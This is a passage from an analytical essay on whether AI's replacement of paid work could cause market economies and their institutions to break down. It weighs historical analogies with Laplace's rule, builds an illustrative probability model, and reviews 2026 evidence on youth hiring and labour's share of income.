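
These forecasts describe adaptation, with most adults still working or looking for work in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute only about half of the fall in labour force participation, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI. Most of the rest comes from an ageing population.

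In Korinek and Suh's simulations, by contrast, output in the 20-year scenario eventually grows by 18 percent a year once machines can do every task. Part of the gap comes from automating every task rather than many, because a few tasks that machines can't do may keep labour scarce. The economist Ben Jones, whose work Agrawal and colleagues summarise, expects physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption to hold back growth even when intelligence is unlimited.

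The 14 percent may be too low, because respondents answered before the mathematical breakthroughs of autumn 2026 and Todd's review found that even AI experts had underestimated recent progress. But correcting it wouldn't change the figures in the table, which already assume rapid progress. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree much more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports that, assuming rapid progress, a tenth of the economists surveyed expected no more than 45.5 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, while another tenth expected at least 61 percent, barely below the share in 2025.

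## How much should the historical record count in forecasting AI's effects?

Economists who agree about how fast AI will improve can still disagree about what it will do to jobs and incomes, so many of them turn to precedent. Goldstein and Salib open their defence of markets and democracy with Marx. They argue that Marx, like people today, lived at the start of a radical change and saw real dangers in it: pressure on wages, growing fortunes and concentrated power. He projected those trends forward and predicted a crisis that never came. In their view, he was wrong because he "could not solve for the equilibrium". Markets created jobs that nobody could have described in advance, such as the ultrasound technician, and elected governments built welfare states. Goldstein and Salib think many pessimists about AI are repeating Marx's mistake.

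### Testing the argument from Marx

Most of what they say about Marx is right. Wages did rise, and private wealth in Britain is much less concentrated than it was before 1914. Their example of market forces breaking up power is weaker. They point out that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel no longer dominate world markets, but new giants have replaced them, and Kwon and colleagues found that the largest 1 percent of American corporations have held a growing share of corporate assets for most of a century.

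The claim that early industrial nations were liberal needs more qualification. Britain in 1840 had secure property rights and freedom of contract, but only about one English person in twenty could vote. Workers won the vote during industrialisation, partly because rulers feared them. If they could win it only while rulers feared them and employers needed them, the history is less reassuring about a future in which neither is true. But most workers in rich countries already have the vote, so they are in a much better position than the handloom weavers were.

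Marx's failure to foresee how institutions would respond is also a reason for uncertainty rather than optimism. Hardly anyone in 1910 foresaw either Sweden's welfare state or Stalin's collective farms.

One famous failure is weak evidence that other forecasts of breakdown will fail. Suppose someone doesn't know whether people who predict breakdown are usually right, and starts by giving each a 50 percent chance of being wrong. By Laplace's rule of succession, learning that one of them was wrong should raise the chance that the next one is wrong to two-thirds. Even that increase is too large here, because Goldstein and Salib chose Marx knowing that he was wrong. A pessimist could choose Durnovo, who correctly told the tsar that war would bring revolution.

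Other false alarms, such as those of the Technocrats and Jeremy Rifkin, make the pattern more convincing. But all of these forecasters were writing about economies in which machines left people plenty of valuable work. The survival of market economies therefore fits both the optimists' theory, that market democracies can adapt to almost any technology, and the pessimists' theory, that these democracies adapt only while employers need workers.

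Goldstein and Salib list five technological changes that liberal societies survived, from the Industrial Revolution to the information age. Suppose the optimists' theory gave a 95 percent chance of surviving each one, and the pessimists' theory gave 90 percent. The chance of surviving all five is then 77 percent under the optimists' theory and 59 percent under the pessimists'. Someone who initially thought the theories equally likely should now give the optimists' theory a 57 percent chance of being true (77 divided by 77 + 59). If both theories gave 95 percent, which is closer to what pessimists believe, the five survivals would not be evidence for either theory over the other.

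Goldstein and Salib accept that AI could make human labour economically irrelevant and that liberal institutions may need radical changes, and they don't claim that history makes AI safe. On a modest reading, they argue that a forecast has to include what voters, courts and firms will do in response. That is good advice, but it leaves open how well those responses will work.

### Choosing cases that resemble AI

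The starting probability depends heavily on which past cases one compares with AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) lists the seven events that came closest to a complete break with the past, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that societies absorbed them all. Whether that is true depends on whose institutions one considers. One of the seven is the exchange of people, crops and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492. European states absorbed it, but the Aztec and Inca states did not survive it, and most of their people died.

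Grouping AI with earlier technologies can also assume that its effects will resemble theirs. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) treats AI as the latest wave of "creative destruction", Schumpeter's term for new firms and products replacing old ones. But it also calls AI "synthetic labor" that replaces thinking as earlier machines replaced muscle. If that is right, the effects of earlier technologies may be a poor guide to those of AI.

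The table applies Laplace's rule to four sets of cases. If *s* of *n* past cases ended in a break, the chance that the next one does is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

| Cases compared with AI | Number of cases | Breaks | Starting probability (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines: steam, electricity, motor vehicles, computers | 4 | 0 | 17 |
| Reforms: two emancipations, factory laws, wider votes, the welfare state | 5 | 0 | 14 |
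| Farming and industrialisation | 2 | 0 sudden, 2 gradual | 25 for a sudden break, 75 for a gradual one |
| Groups whose work lost its value: weavers, samurai, sharecroppers | 3 | 1 | 40 |

With so few cases, changing a single one can change these percentages a lot. If the one break in the last row had not happened, 40 percent would become 20. Adding the telegraph to the machines would lower 17 percent to 14. Counting each machine separately in 20 rich countries would lower it to about 1 percent, but those 80 cases would be far from independent, since the countries used the same machines and traded with one another.

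"Break" also means different things in different rows. For machines and reforms, it means the end of the wider market economy. Emancipation ended slavery, but Parliament and Congress intended that. Reforms are also a poor match for AI, because a legislature can delay them or, unlike an invention, repeal them. Farming and industrialisation are closer in scale. Both changed who owned what and who worked for whom, but this took generations or millennia in the places where they began.

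The groups whose work lost its value come closest to what pessimists fear. For these groups, a break means suddenly losing their income and legal standing. Britain's handloom weavers lost their trade over decades but kept their legal rights. American sharecroppers lost their work faster. Machines picked less than a tenth of the country's cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970. Most Black sharecroppers could not vote until 1965, and governments did little for them, but many found work in the cities.

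Japan's samurai are the one exception. Their lords, and later the national government, paid them hereditary stipends as warriors. In 1873 the government introduced conscription, which let it fight with peasants carrying rifles. Three years later it replaced the stipends with bonds that paid most samurai much less, and banned them from wearing swords in public. A large samurai rebellion failed in 1877. Many of the officials who made these changes were samurai themselves, so belonging to the ruling class did not protect other samurai.

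Even these cases differ from AI in important ways. Goldstein and Salib point out that if AI displaces most workers, the people demanding help will be most of the electorate rather than a small, poor minority, which favours the optimists. But displaced weavers and sharecroppers could move to work that machines couldn't do, and workers displaced by AI may not have that option, which favours the pessimists. No past society has had a majority of voters whose labour was worth almost nothing. Retired people are probably the closest comparison. They do well in rich democracies, but workers pay most of the taxes that support them.

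### An illustrative calculation

One way to avoid choosing a single set of cases is to split the forecast in two. Let *r* be the chance that by 2050 AI does most of the work people are now paid for. Let *f* be the chance that institutions then fail, meaning that within a few years large numbers of people lose their property, their legal rights or any means of living. And let *b* be the chance of a rupture by 2050 from other causes, such as war, if AI doesn't get that far. The chance of rupture in a typical rich market economy is then

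*r* × *f* + (1 − *r*) × *b*.

In the middle case below, AI has a 40 percent chance of replacing most paid work, and institutions have a 15 percent chance of failing if it does. If it doesn't, they have a 4 percent chance of failing. The overall chance that institutions fail is therefore (0.4 × 0.15) + (0.6 × 0.04), or 8.4 percent. The inputs in all three cases are illustrations, not estimates.

| Percent | Sceptical | Middling | Alarmed |
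|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces most paid work (*r*) | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| Institutions then fail (*f*) | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| Rupture otherwise (*b*) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Contribution of AI (*r* × *f*) | 0.5 | 6 | 40 |
| Contribution of other causes | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| **Chance of rupture by 2050** | **2.3** | **8.4** | **41.2** |

To find out which input matters most, we can start from the middling case and change one input at a time.

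| Input changed | Result with the sceptical value (percent) | Result with the alarmed value (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces most paid work | 5.1 | 12.8 |
| Institutions then fail | 4.4 | 22.4 |
| Rupture otherwise | 7.2 | 9.6 |

Varying the chance that institutions fail, *f*, changes the result most, by 18 percentage points. It also matters most if one starts from the sceptical or the alarmed case. This is partly due to the ranges used in the example. For someone sure that *f* lay between 10 and 20 percent, *r* would matter more. But a wide range seems right for *f*, because so few past cases bear on it.

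The historical record therefore counts for much more in some forecasts than in others. It is decent evidence about ruptures from ordinary causes, and the middle estimate of 4 percent is close to the rate in the stock-market samples. It is weak evidence about whether institutions would fail once most labour had lost its value, and almost no evidence about what AI will be able to do. In the sceptical case, ordinary causes account for nearly four-fifths of the total risk, so the sceptic can rely heavily on history. In the alarmed case, they account for about 3 percent. A sceptic who raises *r* because of the recent advances in mathematics should also rely less on the old base rates.

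The speed of change matters too. Suppose institutions would have a 35 percent chance of failing if AI took over most work within five years, but only a 5 percent chance if it took thirty. If the probability of the five-year case is one-third and that of the thirty-year case is two-thirds, the overall chance of failure is 15 percent.

Disagreements between real people seem to divide in a similar way. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 120 conclusions about AI and employment. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts, though podcast guests aren't a representative sample. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but they differed over whether the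 gains would go to a few people and whether displacement would correct itself without new policies. Those two questions are largely about *f*, so better evidence about today's jobs wouldn't settle them.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Most of the early evidence concerns people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with or do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent.

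The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and base pay has barely changed. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these facts without claiming that AI caused them. The gap shrinks once they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected AI as the explanation for an earlier version of the finding. However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when technology firms are left out, which supports the AI explanation.

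French evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are also ending, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

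*Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (CityNews, 2026) reports a different pattern in Canada. It describes a Statistics Canada study that compared the six months before ChatGPT appeared with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs where AI might replace people. If AI were the main cause, one would expect a larger fall in the jobs it might replace. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs did fall, from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but it had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, also mentions American tariffs and swings in immigration. The wide age range could hide an effect on new graduates, since it includes teenagers working in shops.

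Unemployment figures show little sign of mass displacement. HRD America reports that the US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although payrolls shrank slightly. Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026) shows a Canadian rate of 6.4 percent, down 0.3 percentage points from the previous month.

None of this tests whether AI will break market economies, because that forecast is about what happens *after* AI can do most paid work. A 19 percent gap for one age group is consistent with AI going on to replace older workers, and also with firms reorganising and hiring graduates again. Suppose such a gap has a 70 percent chance of appearing by now if AI will replace most work by 2050, and a 50 percent chance if it won't. Seeing the gap should then raise the middling estimate for that replacement from 40 to about 48 percent, and the chance of rupture from 8.4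 to 9.3 percent.

New AI laws don't test it either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. They show that legislatures can act on AI before a catastrophe. But these laws address dangerous systems, not lost wages, and their costs fall on a handful of companies. Replacing the incomes of millions of people would cost far more and face much more opposition.

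### Indicators that would test the claim

A fall in labour's share of income is the most direct sign that AI is replacing paid work. In American business, that share fell by about six percentage points in the dozen years after 2000, so a small drop would not be evidence of a new cause. A fall of more than a percentage point a year for several years, in several countries and outside a recession, would be hard to explain by older trends. A falling share is much less dangerous if wages are rising than if they are falling.

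Two French findings suggest looking first at how income is split between workers and owners. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that computer programming has been losing jobs in France and the United States while the value it adds keeps rising. Genre and Parpais report from a survey of some 7,000 French firms that managers expect AI to raise productivity and modestly reduce employment over the next three years, but don't expect to cut prices much. If the managers are right, and the remaining workers don't get large raises, more of the income will go to owners.

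A shrinking labour share would strain public finances. Rich countries raise roughly half their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, most of it from wages. If a government collects £50 billion from wages and £50 billion from everything else, and wages halve, it has to raise £75 billion from everything else to keep total revenue the same, before it helps anyone who has lost a job. If revenue from profits, property and spending rises as fast as revenue from wages falls, Goldstein and Salib's view that voters can tax AI will look much stronger. If owners move their profits abroad and governments cut support instead, the pessimists' view will look much stronger.

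The test for legislation is how long people wait between losing their wages and receiving something in their place. Makrehchi proposes a similar test, in which AI continues the old pattern if labour markets, schools and law adapt within years, and breaks with it if events overwhelm them within months. Past delays vary widely. Parliament never gave the handloom weavers the minimum wage they sought, while the United States created federal pensions six years after the 1929 crash and paid the first monthly ones in 1940.

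The pandemic is the best recent evidence for the optimists. About 20 million Americans lost their jobs in April 2020, but Congress had already approved cheques and much higher unemployment benefits in late March, and total disposable income rose that spring. The evidence is limited because most people expected the jobs to return, and Congress let the extra benefits expire in 2021. A permanent programme for people whose jobs are not coming back would be much stronger evidence, especially if governments passed it before most of the harm occurred.

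Security of property is the indicator closest to rupture. Warning signs would include governments taking firms without compensation, courts failing to enforce ordinary people's claims to homes and pensions, or new rules that cancel small shareholders' rights. Goldstein and Salib think voters could seize a company that owned all the AI. If they paid compensation, as Britain did for its coal mines, that would be adaptation rather than breakdown. But if AI had already taken over most production, that company would own much of the economy, and seizing it without payment would look much like what happened in Russia in 1918.
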